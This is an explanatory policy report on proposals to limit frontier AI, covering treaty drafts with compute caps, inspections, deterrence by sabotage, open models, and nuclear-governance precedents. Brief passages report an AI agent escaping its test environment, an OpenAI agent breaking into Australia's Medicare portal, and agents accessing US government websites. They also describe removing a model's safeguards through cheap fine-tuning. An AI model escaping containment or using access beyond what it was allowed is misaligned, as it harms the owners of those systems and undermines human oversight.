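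The main objection is that a halt would also delay benefits such as cures for diseases. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the risk and the length of the halt. As a rough calculation, a 10% chance of extinction in a world of about 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while about 60 million people die each year from all causes. If superintelligence could prevent all 60 million deaths a year, and a halt would remove the whole risk of extinction, a halt longer than about 13 years would lead to more deaths than it prevented. At a risk of 1%, the limit would be a little over a year.

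Both assumptions are extreme, since superintelligence would not end death overnight and no treaty would remove all the danger. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Anyone who counts them would accept a much longer halt. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose could last decades, and concede that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and that the United States would give up its lead.

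### Who would run the agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more detailed than earlier proposals, such as the moratorium in Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scher and colleagues present their numbers as best guesses. In a closely related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the writers begin by admitting that they are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

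Any state could join the agreement, but an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it. The Council would decide by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body that would track chips, judge training runs and propose rule changes. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

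Scher and colleagues want worldwide coverage because a smaller agreement would only delay the development of superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

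This arrangement would give two governments great power over everyone else's AI. The vetoes would stop the United States and China from using the Council against each other, but would not protect the other 190 or so states. The treaty would also create national agencies that track researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company could build a superintelligence that obeyed only one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and controllable. It is less convincing to a country that expects neither and would be giving the United States and China control over its access to chips. The Council could invite other states to join its debates or add them as members, but the draft gives them no right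 to a seat.

### What the agreement would forbid

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the treaty would rely on compute limits and count any unauthorised training run above them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
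|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than a hundredth of the compute at which Belfield would have companies notify their governments. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, took about three times the permitted amount. They deliberately set the cap below the frontier because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but regard compute as the best available substitute.

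People could keep using existing models, which would preserve many of AI's benefits. The technical body could also permit larger training runs for safe purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The draft assumes that running existing models cannot do much to advance AI research, which Scher and colleagues thought was true in August 2025. That assumption is much less safe now that agents can complete long software jobs. Scher and colleagues say that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. A treaty signed today would therefore probably need stricter rules than theirs, and people would lose more of the benefits.

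The agreement would also require each country, within 120 days, to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a facility open to monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update a register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, but members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

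The limit of 16 H100s makes small-scale cheating slow. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. Larger secret clusters are more worrying. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to detect. At the same speed, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the cap in about 12 days. But a model just above the cap would hardly be superintelligent, and the same chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶.

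If training methods stayed the same, a secret project could therefore break the rules without getting close to the frontier. But training methods improve, and by the draft's estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run at the 10²⁴ cap could produce a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations at the start. Some advances come much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

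Scher and colleagues therefore add limits on research, which they admit are normally a bad idea. The restrictions would cover:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- ways of spreading training across scattered sites;
- more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them.

The technical body would sort this research into work governments must monitor and work they must ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, could continue.

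To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and put auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. As precedents, the draft cites an international centre that found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists and a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. American courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

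The research limits look like the weakest part of the treaty, although the compute cap would not last long without them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might discover a different approach to AI. Monitoring researchers would also reveal less as AI did more of the research.

### Inspections and responses to violations

If someone produced credible evidence of a secret project, a member could ask for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the host and the requesting country would have to accept the inspectors. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and asylum if they needed it.

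Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on the permanent monitoring of declared sites and on its own spies and satellites, which members promise not to obstruct. A refusal would at least be a warning, but an arrangement meant for governments that don't trust each other should not let a suspected country veto an inspection of itself.

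Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first. If these failed, they could disrupt the project using "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or an air strike. A procedure for settling disputes is meant to keep such measures rare. Keeping chips in known places would also make them easier to disable. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends strict enforcement by arguing that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead even if most understood the danger.

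Those threats could deter a small country that depends on imported chips. They would be much less effective against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Each would hold back mainly because it knows the other would start racing again. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

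### How a cap would end

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence, and could develop it in a project under global monitoring. They would also require strong controls on misuse, but they do not specify who would decide that these conditions had been met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses that question.

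Finke examined eight earlier agreements, among them the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Some had time limits, and many let a state leave after giving notice, but none set out conditions that would void the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly served states that had changed their minds. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

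An AI cap needs something more, because most of its supporters want governments to raise it eventually. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a *relaxation condition* and proposes four tests for one:

1. **Accuracy:** it should show whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it without making AI safer.
2. **Sovereignty:** it should leave governments enough control over their own decisions that they will join and comply.
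3. **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell when somebody has met it.
4. **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in other treaties.

This is also the order of importance that Finke suggests. The ratings below are Finke's own judgements.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
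| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

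According to Finke, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit that organised the 2025 letter, thinks people should never develop certain levels of AI. A treaty with no provision for relaxing its limits would fit that view. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for slower development and more coordination, but said the situation required practical solutions.

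Progress in safety is the only condition Finke rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one trial, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had relaxed the cap after the first result would have done so too soon.

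Finke therefore recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its restrictions. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

This would give governments five years to work out what a good condition would be, but it leaves accuracy, Finke's most important test, for others to deal with later. It also favours the state most eager to resume development, which could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to expire. Under Scher and colleagues' version, the restrictions would continue until the parties agreed that the danger had passed. That would be safer if everyone stayed, but a government that saw no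 end to the restrictions might be less willing to join.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so with a longer notice period, the outsider could finish building before members were free to respond. About 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods longer than four months.

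The calculation assumes a cap so high that a run at the limit needs a frontier data centre. It would not work for Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 chips in an existing building could reach in under two weeks. With a cap that low, no practical notice period would guarantee members time to respond. Members would instead have to keep chips away from outsiders. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

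### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI, one of the companies that a cap would restrain, now supports limits in principle. In its essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. They proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

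This goes further than OpenAI's position a year earlier, when *AI progress and recommendations* said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it. That suggested good enough alignment would make deployment acceptable. Altman and Brockman now argue that even a perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That is a reason to limit the gap between AI and people even after researchers learn to give AI the right goals.

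According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the essay doesn't name a first threshold, an enforcer, or a penalty for laboratories that break the rules. Its only guidance on where to set the first limit is that people must still be able to keep track of what the models do. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

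The essay does suggest a measure, *perplexity*, so that criticism is a little harsh. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity would account for better training methods, because it measures the model itself rather than the resources used to train it. Developers can also often forecast perplexity from smaller training runs, so they could tell whether a planned model was likely to cross the limit.

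Perplexity would be a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Further training can make a model much better at tasks while hardly improving its predictions of text. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it, so rival companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on, and someone would still have to decide the lowest score allowed.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and they say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A voluntary agreement would leave the same problem, because companies that ignored it would gain an advantage over those that complied. Constantin reports that Altman also asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards among countries. Governments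 could make such standards binding, but they would first have to choose the number that OpenAI left out and decide who would judge a company's safeguards.

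## The case against a global regime

The American government has more power over those companies than any other government, and it does not want an international body to set such standards. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Some other opponents of a treaty want democracies to gain a lead in AI before they negotiate. Others want to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, or to make society harder to damage.

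### National law and a "morally binding" promise

One argument for national control is that the three leading developers and most of the computing power are in the United States, so an American law would cover most frontier work without a treaty. American courts could enforce it, and voters could remove the politicians who wrote it. An international body would give rivals a say over American companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objected that such bodies had promoted burdensome rules, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

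This reluctance goes back some years. France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI with other governments in 2020. According to Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?*, the first Trump administration insisted on a clause that kept the partnership from developing "high-level AI norms or policy", and for at least three years the partnership's steering committee took this to mean that its experts could not study AI governance at all.

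The administration's main answer to frontier risks is a one-page document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and the president of OpenAI. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", a line quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out the four things it asks of each company:

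1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team should make sure that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator should check this independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the arrangement and receive the reports.

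Trump called the White House's safety commitment with major AI developers "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He continues to oppose new federal legislation and expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. He also suggested a ten-person board to police AI safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the auditors' reports go only to the company's own board, not to any public authority.

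Some advocates of light regulation approve of the framework. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions open. Companies know their models better than officials do and can change their controls faster than Congress can amend a law. Outside audits also go further than what some developers had accepted before.

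But the commitment lacks what makes national law attractive, because no court can enforce it and voters cannot remove a company's directors. The argument from democratic accountability supports a statute instead, which Trump does not want.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Görgen says the order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines the old one. An American official who writes "super intelligence" may therefore mean any AI, including a spam filter. Anyone negotiating a treaty on superintelligence would first have to specify which systems it covered.

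Supporters of a regime reply that American companies' mistakes affect other countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. The joint commitment would not have helped, because it gives foreign governments no right to a warning. It also does not apply to Chinese laboratories or give Beijing any evidence about what American ones are doing.

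### A lead for the democracies first

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI before bringing in other countries. The coalition would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

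The coalition would not need to trust an autocratic government when cheating could do the most harm. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. A clear lead could also make development safer. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of time, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

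He now puts much more weight on caution than he did in 2024, but he still aims to win. By September 2026 nobody in the industry was calling more loudly for a slower pace, according to Duball, and that month he took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. After the White House meeting, though, he still said that everyone had to work together to "win safely".

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered the original essay within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody wins a race to AGI if nobody can control the result, so a democratic lead would only determine which country lost control first. This objection is weaker against Amodei's later version, in which the leader slows down. But by the estimate in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the leader would have only about six months in which to do so. Tighter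 chip controls might lengthen that period, though they would also give China another reason to distrust the coalition.

Negotiating from strength also becomes harder as a coalition gets stronger. A coalition that was six months ahead might accept limits to avoid a dangerous end to the race, but one that was sure of winning would gain less from them. Its rival would also have good reason to see any offer as a demand for surrender.

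Backovsky and Bryson draw a different lesson from Atoms for Peace, crediting the success of nuclear governance to American leadership combined with an international institution that others regarded as legitimate. They want the United States to lead on AI without monopolising it, and suggest that it work with the EU and possibly China. On this reading, Eisenhower's plan is a precedent for setting up the institution while the leading country is still ahead, and for including rivals.

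### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival might not wait for the democracies to win. This is the starting point of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They argue that a government that sees another country getting close to superintelligence has good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The other country could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

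If each side expects the other to sabotage its AI projects, neither gains by trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could begin with spying and move on to secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could hack the data centre or its power supply and, as a last resort, strike them with missiles. To keep such a conflict from escalating, Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what they would do and to put large data centres far from cities.

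They argue against relying on a moratorium because nobody has a good way to verify or enforce one. Deterrence requires no treaty, and it works on governments that don't care about AI safety but fear their rivals. It could start at once, because large data centres are expensive, fragile and hard to hide. It would also leave states free to develop ordinary AI, as long as none made a bid for dominance.

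Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it is hard for a government to know when a rival's AI project has become dangerous enough to sabotage. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could have missed. Under MAIM, a government must act before the harm occurs, based on its judgement of what the rival's project will become. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, pressed this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and buildings are visible from outside, but a breakthrough in training methods may not be.

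Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies recognise 80% of the real bids but mistake 10% of the ordinary projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 40 of the 50 bids and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950 projects. If a government attacked every flagged project, about 70% of its targets would be harmless, and it would still miss ten bids.

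The threshold is unclear too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about AI that improves itself with little human help, but companies already use AI for much of their research, and their reliance on it is growing gradually. If the American government thinks the line is at full automation and the Chinese government thinks it is at half, an American laboratory could cross the Chinese line without anyone in Washington realising it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked despite vague red lines before. That is true, but governments in the Cold War could see the tanks and ships involved in an invasion or a blockade, and were mostly guessing about how a rival would respond.

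Advocates of a regime would use an agreement to settle the threshold in advance and to send in inspectors, who would give each side better evidence than its spies could. In the example above, if inspectors cut the rate of false alarms from 10% to 1%, about four out of five flagged projects would be real bids. Force could remain available as a backup, as it is in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Deterrence is therefore a weak argument against having a treaty at all, but it does suggest that two nuclear powers might obey one mainly because they fear what would happen if it collapsed.

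### Resilience and open models

All these strategies assume that the main task is to control who builds the most powerful AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider societal resilience the most neglected defence. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, partly because models do much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

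Narayanan and Kapoor explain how resilience would work in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, so restricting the model does little good. Email filters and better-protected accounts can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. These defences still work if a dangerous model leaks or a foreign government refuses to sign a treaty. A policy of limiting models to a few companies and governments fails once somebody copies one, and everyone who relied on the policy is then unprepared. It also concentrates power in those companies and governments.

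Open-weight models are AI models that anybody can download. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, people turn to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and unapproved services, where nobody can supervise them. Only 30 countries host public cloud data centres with the graphics chips that AI runs on, so for most of the others a downloaded model is the most practical way to have their own AI.

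Gomes also denies that closed models are safe. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on as few as ten harmful examples, using the company's own paid service at a cost of less than $0.20. Any company that lets customers adapt a model this way has the same weakness.

The evidence for displacement is uneven. A survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden chatbots is weak evidence about terrorists or rival states. Smuggling is more relevant. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 5,000 chips. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ training operations, Belfield's threshold for notifying a government, in about another eight months. Smugglers evaded the chip controls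 on a large scale, but this does not prove that China would have had fewer chips without them.

The comparison between open and closed models also omits a difference in control. A company can watch how customers adapt a closed model, block those who abuse it and fix the weakness they exploited, but nobody can do this with a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Gomes accepts that the benefits and dangers of open models come together, and wants safeguards in the chips themselves, overseen by a multilateral body comparable to the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore argues against blanket restrictions on access and for a different kind of global regime.

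Those who want limits on frontier AI reply that society becomes resilient largely by learning from harm. Banks improved their defences after frauds, and hospitals after cyberattacks. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody would be able to apply what they had learned. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely that is, and neither Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan nor their opponents have proved their forecasts.

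For lesser dangers, the two approaches fit together well. A country can improve its email filters without a treaty, but screening orders for synthetic DNA would require laboratories in every country to take part, and a government can repair its systems sooner if others report attacks promptly. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed American government websites, something OpenAI had not noticed. This supports having many independent people watch AI, which resilience requires and which could also help an inspection agency.

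### The fear of a captured or oppressive world body

Some opponents fear that a global regime strong enough to control AI could become tyrannical. In an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025, the investor Peter Thiel warned that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a totalitarian world state. He suggested that a government that wanted to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI might end up controlling every computer and recording every keystroke. The economist Bryan Caplan made a more general argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past dictatorships faced competition from freer countries, and their subjects could see that people elsewhere lived better. An oppressive world government would face neither pressure, so it could last much longer.

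The powers of a global AI regime could grow without anyone intending to create a world government. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would already have officials keep track of AI researchers. As training methods improved, a body with the same aim would have to monitor ever smaller computers or ban more kinds of research.

AI companies could also capture an international regulator through their expertise. Since July 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting to set up their own standards body, which Görgen says they plan to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. A new international agency with few specialists might find it easiest to adopt the companies' rules and hire their staff. Small competitors and poorer countries would then have to comply with standards that suited the largest developers.

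Defenders of a regime answer that an international agency is not a government. The IAEA, for example, has no police and can inspect a state only with its consent. Backovsky and Bryson attribute much of the agency's effectiveness to a secretariat independent enough to contradict powerful members. They cite 2003, when Director-General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons, contradicting the American case for war. The United States invaded anyway. The agency had resisted capture by its most powerful member, but it lacked the power to oppress anyone.

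The danger an international body poses depends on what it controls. An inspectorate would hold secrets that a member might steal, and it could do harm by certifying those it favors and condemning their rivals. A joint laboratory with a monopoly on frontier AI would control the AI itself, and whoever took over the laboratory would face no competitor. Vetoes, a narrow mandate and a right to withdraw would all make oppression less likely, but each would also make it easier for a powerful state to escape the rules.

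Supporters of a regime also argue that whoever won a race to a controllable superintelligence could rule over others even without a treaty. Thiel's fear of concentrated power is a good reason to prefer inspectors to a single world laboratory, but not a reason to think power would stay dispersed if governments did nothing.

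## What the nuclear institutions did and whether their methods carry over

In 1946 the American government proposed to control nuclear weapons through an international authority that would be much more like a world laboratory than an inspectorate. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still use research reactors and radioactive medicines under licence. The plan came from a report named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the two officials who led the work. Government advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had drawn it up within eight months of the bombing of Hiroshima.

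The advisers thought inspection alone would fail because, if governments ran their own plants, inspectors would have to tell peaceful work from military work that used the same machines. If the authority alone could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Supporters of a single international AI laboratory now make much the same argument.

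### Inspection first or disarmament first

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added a requirement that violators always be punished, with no member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them all within three months, then work out the controls.

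Either order would have exposed one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreigners and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The Soviet Union abstained when a UN commission adopted the American plan in December 1946, blocked it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested a bomb in 1949. Backovsky and Bryson count Baruch's plan among the early failures of nuclear governance.

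The failure of the Baruch Plan is an awkward precedent for people who want to coordinate before AGI. In 1946 the danger was clear, only one country had the weapon, and both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted international control. An AI agreement would raise the same question of timing, because the parties would have to decide whether laboratories stop before or after inspectors arrive. Splitting the exchange into small steps would reduce the risk to each side at any moment. Baruch also offered stages, but the United States would have given up its bombs only in the last one.

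### A bargain between unequal states

Governments eventually built a much more modest institution, the IAEA. According to Trevor Findlay's chapter on the agency in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), President Eisenhower first imagined a kind of bank, where advanced countries would deposit nuclear material for the agency to supply to others for peaceful use. But by the time the IAEA opened in 1957, the United States was already helping other countries directly, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. The bank never came about, and the agency became an inspectorate instead.

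At first, countries accepted inspection mainly as a condition of getting foreign nuclear supplies. The NPT, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, made inspection a legal duty for every member without nuclear weapons. Those members also promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may develop civilian nuclear power with help from others, and the five members that already had the bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

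The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT do not have to accept inspections, though they can volunteer for some. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, but as members of the IAEA they can sit on its board and judge whether other countries are complying with it. Disarmament has also gone backwards. Di Sario (2026) reports in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* that the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Findlay advises the designers of an AI regime not to divide countries permanently into haves and have-nots.

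### How safeguards work

A nuclear inspection is part of a longer procedure:

1. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the designs of its nuclear plants.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that enters and leaves.
3. Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that they can tell later whether anyone has moved anything.
4. They visit the plant, measure the material and compare the results with the accounts.
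5. They wipe surfaces with cloths. From specks of uranium too small to see, a laboratory can work out how far someone has enriched it.
6. Analysts compare the findings with satellite images, published information and sometimes intelligence from member states.
7. If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members, and none has a veto.
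8. The Board can declare the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Its five permanent members can each veto this.

The accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 518 kg, the missing 2 kg may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a theft. This is hard to settle at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error comes to 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors use the seals and cameras partly because accounting alone cannot rule out a theft.

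The agency defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It aims to detect a diversion within a time that depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and about 90% of the uranium in a typical bomb.

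| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Nuclear verification is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots it €171.4 million in 2026, out of an operating budget of €436.1 million. The verification budget is roughly 2% of Belfield's lowest estimate for a single computing cluster of the GPT-6 generation. Findlay puts the number of inspectors at roughly 200, and the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year.

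Governments are still reluctant to pay. They agreed to freeze the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, which is a cut after inflation. According to an EU statement, members had not paid €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of what they owed.

Inspectors can conclude more about some countries than others. For 2024, the IAEA reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had so little nuclear material that they came under a simplified agreement from the 1970s, which limits checks too severely for the agency to conclude anything now. For most countries, the agency concludes only that the material they declared has stayed in peaceful use. The EU (2026) noted that for 2025 the agency could also rule out undeclared material in only 75 states, and was still evaluating another 63.

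### Four tests of the system

**Iraq** hid a uranium enrichment programme from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It had joined the NPT in 1969 and let them visit its declared reactors and fuel, but it ran part of the secret programme in other buildings on a site they regularly visited. In practice the IAEA checked only what states declared. Western intelligence agencies also missed much of the programme, partly because Iraq used an enrichment method from the 1940s that they considered obsolete. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to give them full access.

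Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask about more activities and visit undeclared sites. It is voluntary, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria are among the countries that have not brought it into force. A treaty that let AI inspectors visit only registered data centres would repeat the original mistake of inspecting only declared sites.

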